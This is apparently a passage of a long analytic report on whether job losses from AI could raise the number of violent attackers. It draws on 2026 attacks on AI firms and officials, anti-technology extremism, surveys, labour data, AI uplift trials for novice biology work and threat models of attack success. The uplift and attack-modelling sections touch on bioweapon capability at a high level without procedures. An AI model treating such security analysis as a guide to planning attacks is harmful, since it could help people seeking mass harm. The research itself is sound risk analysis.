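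In mid-September, vandals smashed windows and sprayed anti-AI graffiti at Mila, Quebec's AI institute in Montreal, and damaged an AI company's building nearby. One slogan read "burn the data centers". *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police thought about ten people took part. Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman they found near the scene and released her without conditions.

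Threats against local officials also spread beyond Indianapolis. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported in September that officials were facing threats as opposition to data centres grew across the United States. In May, the Soufan Center, a security research group, had warned that online rhetoric was turning towards direct threats against officials who approve projects, according to the security scholar Russell Lundberg in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*.

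Lubrano adds several European incidents, none of which targeted an AI company. Early in the year, a group called Vulkangruppe cut off power to thousands of people in Berlin. On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, saboteurs near Bourges in France, allegedly members of an anarchist cell, cut power to arms factories. A few days earlier, Italian police had detained a person in Rome who allegedly planned terrorist acts inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Kaczynski killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology that began in 1978.

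### What the suspects wanted

| Stated or apparent motive | Incidents in 2026 | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of human extinction | Firebomb at Altman's home and threats at OpenAI, 10 April | Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges and also faces federal charges |
| Opposition to data centres | Shots at Gibson's home, 6 April; threats to other local officials | No known suspect in the shooting |
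| Loss of jobs to AI | None | None |
| Other: hostility to AI or technology in general | Vandalism in Montreal; sabotage in Berlin and near Bourges; alleged plot in Rome | Montreal police released the woman they questioned; Italian police detained one person |
| Unknown | Shot allegedly fired towards Altman's home, 12 April | Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun |

No suspect is known to have lost work to AI. Lundberg notes that nobody has identified any personal stake the suspect in the Altman case had in AI. If the defence is right about his psychosis, even fear of extinction may be only part of the explanation.

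However, the lack of any known case linked to AI job loss is weak evidence. News reports say little about the other suspects' working lives, and nobody knows who shot at Gibson's home. Police have arrested or detained four people over these incidents: Moreno-Gama, the two people in San Francisco and the person in Rome. Even if half of all such attackers had lost work to AI, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that nobody in a group of four had.

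Reporters look for attacks on AI companies and data centres, or for attackers who mention AI. A man who lost his job to software and then attacked strangers might never mention AI, so the table would not include his case. Most of the American mass attackers in the Secret Service study had no particular victim in mind. The fire at the Kimberly-Clark warehouse in April is a borderline case, because the accused worker had a job that automation threatens but complained only about pay.

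The motives in the table also differ in what would satisfy the person. Lundberg argues that anger over a lost job or a local data centre has a natural limit, because the person wants something concrete. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone has no such limit, and almost any act can seem justified. Such people are rare, but their number could grow as AI advances even if nobody loses a job, so an increase in attacks on AI companies would not by itself show that job losses were the cause.

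The kind of anger behind a single incident may be unclear. Whoever wrote "No Data Centers" may have been worried about electricity bills or may have wanted to stop AI everywhere.

### Lubrano on anti-technology extremism

Lubrano places the attacks in a longer history of what he calls anti-technology extremism, whose ultimate goal is to eradicate technology. Its supporters believe technology threatens people in three ways. The material threat includes lost work, exploitation and inequality. The ontological threat is to people's sense of identity and control over their lives. The existential threat is to the survival of humanity or nature.

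Anti-technology extremists tend to see technology as one "mega-machine" of interdependent parts, with people as its cogs. They conclude that regulating one product achieves little and that the whole system must go. AI has become a favourite symbol of that system. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) lists the three movements in which Lubrano found these ideas: insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. These movements have attacked both infrastructure and people who represent technology.

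Most workers who lose jobs to AI would not fit this description, even if some became violent. A laid-off translator who wants the old job back is not trying to abolish technology. Most Luddites would not fit either, since they left alone the machines they did not object to. Lubrano's account is therefore more useful for understanding where an angry person might find a violent ideology than for predicting how many workers will become angry.

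Lubrano describes a quiet rise over the past fifteen years in the number of people and groups with extreme anti-technology views, and an escalation of violence in recent years. The escalation is hard to check because, as he acknowledges, there is no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks and many attacks have been misclassified. For example, researchers have often listed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Without a consistent count, an increase in news coverage could be mistaken for an increase in attacks.

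### How AI might create the conditions for violence

A 2026 study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, which Lundberg also draws on, builds on Lubrano's work. It argues that terrorism researchers have concentrated on how violent people might use AI and have neglected how AI could change the conditions that lead to violence. The study expects anger about AI to spread well beyond the three movements Lubrano identified, and often to arise outside any movement. It groups the possible grievances into three areas:

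- The economic order, which covers lost jobs, the concentration of wealth in a few companies, and the burden that data centres place on local water and electricity.
- State and institutional power, which covers weak regulation and the use of AI in surveillance and war. It also includes fear of extinction, when people believe that no institution will act in time.
- Social and personal life, which covers isolation, loss of identity and direct injuries, such as suicides after long conversations with chatbots.

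The three areas can reinforce one another. A worker may lose their income, then feel abandoned by the government, and then feel humiliated because being replaced by a machine seems to show that their hard-won skill was worth little.

According to the study, AI is unusual in that it often causes harm without any identifiable person being responsible. New software may make a worker redundant although no executive decided to get rid of that worker. An algorithm may refuse someone's benefits because of a choice made months earlier by designers who didn't know the claimant existed. The study calls this the accountability gap and predicts that people who can't find the person responsible will blame whoever or whatever is visible, such as a well-known executive, a councillor or a data centre.

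The gap could also make violence less likely. The study says that having a named target helps turn discontent into violence, so people without one might stay angry but not act. A labourer in 1830 knew which farmer had bought the threshing machine, but someone whom no employer hires may not know whether AI was the reason, let alone whom to blame. Workers who lose jobs to foreign competition or a recession often cannot name a culprit either. The Gibson shooting would fit the study's prediction if the attacker's complaint was about AI in general. But the councillor had supported a particular project, so the attacker may have blamed someone who was partly responsible for it.

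The study's second argument is that if AI spreads faster than societies can adapt, more people will be harmed before they have any lawful way to get help. Societies usually absorb new technology through retraining, unemployment benefits, labour law and regulation, all of which take years to change. The study argues that feeling there is nowhere to turn is the most consistent precondition for violence. Governments could therefore help by speeding up benefits and appeals, even if nobody slowed AI down.

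One objection to the study is that hundreds of millions of people have the worries it describes, but only a handful have allegedly acted on them. The author replies that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient, and that the ordinary processes of radicalisation then affect a very small number of aggrieved people. On this view, the framework is useful because it shows where grievances are concentrated and whom attackers might blame.

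This reply rightly avoids treating every angry person as a potential attacker, but it leaves out how the number of attackers depends on the number of aggrieved people. If one in ten million aggrieved people carries out an attack, another 50 million would mean five more attackers. There might be no more attackers if the newcomers are less committed than the people who were already angry. The reply is also nearly true by definition, because an attack counts as AI-related only if the attacker had some complaint about AI.

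Lundberg says the study found that anger is moving from distant executives to local officials. The study cannot show this, because it is a theoretical paper that offers categories and historical comparisons without testing them on a representative set of attacks.

### Fear of technology and approval of violence

Surveys provide some evidence on a much larger number of people, though they measure opinions rather than actions. A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults, as quoted by GNET. "Robust" usually means that a result holds up when researchers change the analysis, not that the link is large. People who distrust institutions may be both more afraid of technology and more willing to approve of violence, in which case the fear would not be the cause. Fear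 of technology also covers much more than fear of losing a job.

Support for violence fell in mid-2026, according to a preprint listed in UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*. Opposition to AI was growing at the time, which suggests that fear did not have a strong effect on support for violence across the whole population. The group's previous survey, of more than 8,000 adults, found support largely stable between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026).

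The fall is some evidence against a large effect of AI, but other influences may have hidden a smaller one. Party politics, for example, clearly affects the answers. PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who agreed that violence might be needed to save the country dropped significantly after Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

A separate UC Davis study, more relevant to lost income, followed the same people from 2022 to 2023 and recorded events in their lives. Support for political violence fell among 19.9 per cent, rose among 14.2 per cent and did not change among the rest. People whose finances had improved were more likely to have become less supportive, while those who had given up on politics were more likely to have become more supportive. However, among people who in 2022 considered violence usually or always justified for at least one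 political aim, no life event was clearly linked to a change of mind. Money may therefore influence people with mild views more than the few already committed to violence, who matter most when estimating the number of potential attackers.

Reported support for political violence depends heavily on the question asked. PRRI found that 20 per cent of Americans agreed that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country, while 77 per cent disagreed. Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) asked about specific acts, such as murdering a political opponent, and found that less than 1 per cent endorsed them. Even half of 1 per cent would be more than a million adults, so both figures far exceed the number of people who carry out attacks.

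Approval can be much higher for a particular unpopular victim. In an Emerson College poll in December 2024, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 29 said the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was completely or somewhat acceptable. Lubrano writes that Moreno-Gama was reportedly inspired by Luigi Mangione, the man accused of that killing. Public approval may therefore matter more because it encourages someone already thinking of attacking than because it indicates how many people might attack.

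### The "anti-tech extremist" label

US police and intelligence agencies have begun to treat violent opposition to technology as a distinct threat. In May 2026, WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. In one report, a New York counterterrorism bureau warned that upheaval caused by AI in the next five years might lead to large protests, civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED found no public DHS or FBI guide to domestic extremism that used the term "anti-tech violent extremism", and noted that the term groups together a wide range of ideologies.

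The agencies have a reasonable case for paying attention. Their reports mention possible attacks on data centres and power systems, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. A bulletin from Virginia warned that anti-government extremists might watch technology sites to plan attacks. Gibson had no warning before the shooting, and other councillors have little or no security. The FBI told WIRED, in a reply quoted by SOFX, that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

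The label can easily extend to people who have done nothing violent. Hundreds of organisations in 42 states oppose data centres, and officials have removed or arrested speakers at hearings in at least six states, according to the Miami Herald. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* suggests that the threat of terrorism could give the Trump administration, which favours the AI industry, a convenient reason to watch its critics.

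AI companies may be watching anti-AI activists too. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed activism as a "global threat". AI companies have good reason to look out for threats of violence after police arrested a man who was allegedly carrying executives' addresses. But tracking people just because they campaign against AI would give them a new reason to distrust the companies.

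Lubrano argues that ignoring, condemning or repressing lawful concerns could deepen grievances and support the most radical groups' claims. He still wants better protection for people and infrastructure, and wants the authorities to break up violent networks. The West Point study makes a similar argument from the history of protests against nuclear power. Governments that talked to opponents early avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them faced more radical movements. This comparison may partly reverse cause and effect, because governments are more likely to use force against movements that are already radical.

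A survey of 1,713 American adults around the 2024 election, reported in *Fueling the fire* (2026), provides some support for Lubrano's warning about ignoring people's concerns. Among those who thought public officials didn't care about their opinions, angrier people were more supportive of undemocratic or violent behaviour, including sending threatening messages to party leaders, according to PsyPost. The survey did not test whether police monitoring makes people feel ignored.

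Lawful opposition can give people a real chance of getting what they want. Lundberg describes how New York's taxi and rideshare drivers, whose union has 28,000 members, pressed the state to withdraw a plan for driverless taxis. In Indianapolis, a neighbourhood group that opposed the data centre condemned the shooting (Mirror Indy, 2026). Opponents have since campaigned to unseat councillors, including Gibson (*Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors*, Indianapolis Business Journal, 2026). An agency that treated such groups as suspects would also risk losing the help of the people most likely to hear about a planned attack and report it.

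Even researchers who warn against overreaction can recommend very broad monitoring. The West Point study advises security agencies to watch for language about displacement, accountability and lost status, which millions of people use when they talk about AI. Lundberg complains that nobody treats this year's graduates as a security question, although by his own account they have only booed speakers who praised AI. Graduates who cannot find work may need help, but their numbers alone are no reason for the police to watch them.

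## How AI changes who loses work and how much skill an attack needs

Few people in the United States seem to have lost a job to AI so far, but young people may be finding it harder to get a first one. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that this is 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. Their report says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

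This does not mean that AI has put 1.5 million people out of work. A slowdown in white-collar growth of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for any reason, would produce the whole gap. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Many people who miss out on an office job also find a different kind of job. In November, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

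### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers blame AI for a growing share of layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted 692,510 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 142,393 of these, or 21 per cent, to AI, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The number attributed to AI was 160 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025, but less than 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary year.

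Technology companies have announced the most cuts this year, but other industries now cite AI too. In November, AI accounted for 28 per cent of announced cuts, many of them at insurers and makers of consumer goods, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

These figures record only the reasons employers give. A company may blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are weak, or not mention AI to avoid bad publicity. Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. Total announced cuts were also 41 per cent lower than a year earlier, but more than half of that fall came from government, which had made unusually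 large cuts in 2025.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records provide the most detailed evidence on hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI models could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three.

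0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

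The 19 per cent figure overstates how many young people have no work. Someone who can't get a programming job and becomes a hotel receptionist instead may lower employment in the exposed group and raise it in the other, so the gap may count that person twice. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2 per cent lower than in November 2022.

A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), also suggests that many graduates end up in worse jobs. Among new graduates whose degree subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. These graduates may be harmed more by losing status than by poverty.

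The people most affected so far seem to be young, educated and trained for office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that women's jobs are more exposed to AI on average. Men carry out nearly all mass attacks, so if most of the people who lose work are women, the pool of potential attackers should grow by less than one would expect from the total number of lost jobs.

There is less evidence from other countries. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that early-career employment had also declined, but that firms adopting AI mainly reorganised tasks and did not cut staff.

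### How much AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and adjust for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of it opened before ChatGPT was released. It is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. In a summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they do the analysis.

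Other economists have looked for an effect of AI on graduate unemployment and not found one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made no difference. Unemployment rose for young people with and without degrees, which the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats as evidence against AI as the main cause.

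Remote work is another possible explanation, since beginners are harder to train at a distance. According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and jobs that people can do remotely.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop is missing from the payroll figures for analysts but doesn't count as unemployed. AI probably explains part of the fall in junior hiring, since the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated in work that AI automates. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people would have a better job, or any job, without AI.

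### Never being hired

People who never get hired because of AI could react differently from laid-off workers, and some differences suggest a higher risk. They are mostly young, and young men in Brazil responded most strongly to losing a job. They also get no severance pay and usually cannot claim the kind of unemployment insurance that seemed to reduce crime in Brazil, because it requires a work history.

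Other differences suggest a lower risk. A person who has never worked for a company has no passwords, no knowledge of the building and no manager to resent, which should mean fewer workplace attacks and less insider sabotage. Many young people can also live with their parents, return to study or choose another career before they have a mortgage and children.

People who are never hired may also not know who to blame. In *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (NPR, 2026), one engineering graduate said that about 450 applications had led to 19 interviews and no offers. Someone in this position might blame AI even if it had no effect, so beliefs about AI and jobs could affect the number of attackers separately from AI's actual effect on jobs.

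### Experiments on expecting job loss

Beliefs about AI and jobs can change political attitudes before many jobs disappear. In a 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs analysed a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in politics.

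They then ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaced human workers or created new jobs. According to the University of Vienna, those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI. The differences were statistically significant, meaning chance is an unlikely explanation, but they may have been small. Reading about a possible future is also a much weaker experience than failing to find work.

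The effects of such reading may not last. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most of them read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The other two statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

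This experiment tested the effects of political messages, not of losing a job, and the messages did not noticeably change how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs. It also shows that far fewer people may act than say they will. About 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did, although signing took a few clicks and carried no risk.

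Neither experiment measured violence or support for it. People who lose interest in politics may be less likely to join any political cause, including a violent one. But someone who decides that lawful politics cannot help might become more open to violence. Battiston and colleagues found that the statements increased polarisation between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions among people who were not in work, education or training, but reduced it in the sample as a whole. This difference deserves a follow-up, but all the petitions were lawful, so it is at most a sign that people without work respond differently to political messages about AI.

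### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift, researchers usually give one group AI and another group only the internet, and compare the results:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

The easiest tests use written questions. In the *Virology Capabilities Test*, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 per cent of difficult laboratory questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. Other tests ask people to write a plan. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, plans to obtain a biological weapon scored an average of 25 per cent when people had only the internet and 63 per cent when they also had Claude Opus 4, which is about 2.5 times as high.

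A good plan is not much use to someone who cannot carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave about half of them, chosen at random, access to AI models as well as the internet. The participants attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory.

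Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

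The trial is good evidence that AI models in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it was too small to show that they made no difference. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to about 13 per cent, the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the change.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. The participants had a working laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find or build in secret. But a determined terrorist might spend years on the work and learn to use AI much better than the participants did. The models are also about a year and a half old, so a similar trial with the models of late 2026 could give a very different result.

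### What developers concluded about their 2026 models

Developers' own judgements are more recent and more worrying. Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, a safety report from September 2026, treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

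Developers may treat a model as having reached a threshold because they can no longer rule the danger out, even if no beginner has built a weapon with it. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The companies' judgements are therefore compatible with the laboratory trial, even though the trial sounds more reassuring.

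How much an attacker can get from a model also depends on its safeguards. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such filters work only on models that a company runs itself. Anyone can download the best open models, which are only some months behind the frontier, and try to remove their safeguards.

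### Familiar attacks and failed attacks

Most terrorist attacks do not involve biology or any other science, and many analysts expect AI to only modestly improve the methods attackers already use. According to *Safety and Security Risks of Generative AI to 2025* (2023), a British government assessment, AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. On this view, an attacker might use a chatbot for research or propaganda but would carry out much the same attack without it.

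Some early cases fit this expectation. On 1 January 2025 a US soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself, and seven other people had minor injuries. He had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attack, and OpenAI said it had given him information that was already public. His questions also left a record the police could read, so using AI may make some attackers easier to catch.

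Analysts who are more concerned point out that many attacks fail. On 21 July 2005, four men tried to repeat the bombings that had killed 52 people in London two weeks earlier, but none of their main charges exploded. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have hurt anyone. If AI could find attackers' mistakes as a patient expert would, more attacks could succeed even if no more people wanted to attack.

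Both views may be right, but about different kinds of attack. If AI prevented every technical failure, a simple attack that now works 80 per cent of the time would succeed a quarter more often, while a difficult one that now works 5 per cent of the time would succeed 20 times as often. AI is unlikely to come close to preventing every failure, because an attacker also needs materials, money and time to work undetected.

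Experts take the possibility seriously for the most difficult attacks. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These are opinions with almost no history to check them against, but they imply that AI could matter far more for rare, severe attacks than for common ones.

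### AI as a cause of both changes

AI may put skilled people out of work while making their skills less necessary for an attack. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and grown among experienced workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge. AI seems to be replacing people whose main asset is codified knowledge, which it can also give to would-be attackers.

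Suppose ten more people wanted to carry out a difficult attack. The table uses invented figures to show how many of them could do so, depending on their background, if AI supplied most of the textbook knowledge but little of the practical skill.

| Background of the ten people | Able without AI | Able with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant training | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A relevant degree but no experience | 0.4 | 0.5 |
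| Years of practical experience | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Without AI, the graduates in the example are four times as dangerous as the untrained people, but with AI they are only slightly more dangerous. The number of people who lose work therefore matters more, and their degrees matter less. This weakens the concern, from the study of Palestinian bombers, that a shortage of good jobs gives armed groups more capable recruits. But experienced people are still by far the most dangerous in the example, and there is little sign in the payroll data that they are losing their jobs to AI.

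That could change if AI and robots became able to do practical laboratory and engineering work. Employers would need fewer experienced staff, and some people with rare skills would lose their careers. The same machines could let people without those skills do the work, unless the machines' makers and owners controlled who could use them and for what.

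## What the cases have in common and what a threat model should assume

The eight cases range from broken threshing machines to a firebomb at an executive's home. Few of them measure the same thing, so the comparison is rough.

| Case | Who lost what | Kind of harm | Strength of evidence | Size of effect | What reduced the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1811–1832 | Farm labourers lost winter threshing; textile workers lost pay or work | Riots, machine breaking, arson | Good for riots | Riots in 26% of parishes with a recorded machine, 14% of others | Other work nearby |
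| Layoffs in Brazil and Europe | Workers lost jobs in mass layoffs | Theft, violence, other crime | Strong | 23% more prosecutions in Brazil, about 20% more charges in Norway | Benefits in Brazil, while they lasted |
| US mass attacks | Some attackers had lost jobs; more had lost money | Shootings and other mass attacks | Weak | Perhaps 2 to 7 times the usual risk in the month after leaving a job | Unclear, though oil windfalls led to fewer shootings |
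| Palestinian bombers | Their districts had high unemployment | Suicide attacks | Suggestive | 5 points more unemployment: 7 points more attackers with higher education, no clear change in number | Untested |
| Islamic State recruits and engineers | Jobs, or the careers they had trained for | Joining violent groups | Suggestive | 1 point more unemployment: 16% more recruits near Syria, but not farther away | Possibly good careers, as for Saudi engineers |
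| Insiders | Jobs, rank or influence at work | Computer sabotage, possibly the anthrax letters | Weak | Job loss triggered 47% of sabotage cases, but few were layoffs | Closing accounts promptly |
| Soviet scientists and Liberian ex-fighters | Pay and standing; income from fighting | Selling weapons knowledge; illegal work and recruitment | Weak for the scientists, strong for Liberia | Few known transfers; a fifth less illegal work after farm training | Other paid work, travel controls, payments still to come |
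| AI-related attacks, 2026 | No known loss of work to AI | Firebomb, shots, threats, vandalism | None on job loss | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence is strongest for the least extreme harms, such as theft and riots, so anyone modelling terrorism or mass murder has to use an effect size from more common offences or guess.

Cash or alternative work reduced harm in Brazil and Liberia, where researchers could best test this, and probably in England too. But theft rose after layoffs in Norway despite generous benefits, and insurgents in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines were less violent where unemployment was higher.

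The cases differ in who reacts. In Brazil, young men who had not been in their jobs long responded most, and education made no difference. Islamic State and other Islamist groups drew many educated men. Theft and political violence may attract different people, in which case an effect measured for one is a poor guide to the other.

The cases also differ in timing and spread. Crime in Brazil rose after the layoff, but violence in Norway began to rise the year before a layoff, and the main suspect in the anthrax case still had his job. One riot in 1830 led to several more, whereas laid-off Brazilians seem to have acted separately.

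### How existing models treat the number of attackers

Most threat models take the number of people who want to attack as given and focus on what those people can do. *Who Should We Fear More*, by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, compares a few powerful actors with many weak ones, using a risk-chain model in which every actor must complete the same steps.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a powerful actor completes each step of an attack 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent, and that there are 1,000 times as many weak actors. If the attack takes ten steps, a powerful actor is about 59,000 times (3 to the power of 10) as likely to finish, so a successful attacker is probably powerful. If it takes three, a powerful actor is only 27 times as likely to finish, so a successful attacker is probably weak. Job loss would mostly add weak actors, so it would matter far more for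 attacks with few steps than for those with many, where it would hardly matter. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits people most, so AI that helps only with the easier steps may change little.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument holds for a residual of any size, as long as it is never empty. He also considers shrinking the residual by changing people's motives as a possible way to make such a world safer. In a later essay quoted by Mind Matters (2021), Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe list "revenge for perceived injustices" among the residual's motives. Losing work could supply that motive, but the essay's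 point is that some such people will always exist.

The size of the residual matters least in the extreme case Bostrom describes. If the residual carried out ten successful attacks a year on average, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 99.995 per cent. Halving the residual would lower that chance only to 99.3 per cent. If the residual instead averaged one successful attack in a thousand years, halving it would halve the yearly risk. Preventing people from becoming attackers therefore does the most good while attacks are still difficult.

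Righetti models one such attack, an epidemic that a lone attacker starts deliberately. The model divides people into about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning. The model keeps the size of each group fixed and assumes that AI doubles the share of people in the two less skilled groups who would try, but it does not include hardship as a factor.

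Righetti's figures also suggest whose job losses matter. If we multiply the central values, biologists with doctorates make up about half of the people who could do the laboratory work without AI coaching and would try in a given year, so the job market for biologists would matter most. With AI coaching they make up about a tenth, and the job market for graduates in general would matter most.

Other models let the number of attackers change, but only because AI makes attacks easier or more tempting. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the harm. It does not claim to cover diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market. It also measures AI's contribution by comparing what attackers could do with and without AI. That comparison could miss the effect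 of job loss, because someone who turns to attacks after losing their job to AI adds to the number of attackers even if they don't use AI.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. None of the four terms consistently accounted for most of the added risk. The nine experts who gave estimates for one of the models disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about the chance of success. Data on attackers are scarce because they rarely publish anything about themselves.

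It is also easy to confuse wanting to attack with being able to. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply the rate of attempts by the rate of success and the severity. They expect AI planning help to raise the rate of attempts because it expands "the pool of capable actors". Benefits or jobs would do little about that increase, because it comes from greater ability. A model that combines desire and ability in one rate of attempts cannot show which remedy would work.

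*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky's argument that very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. AI could increase that number by giving the skills to people who already have a motive, and job losses could increase it by giving a motive to a few people who already have the skills.

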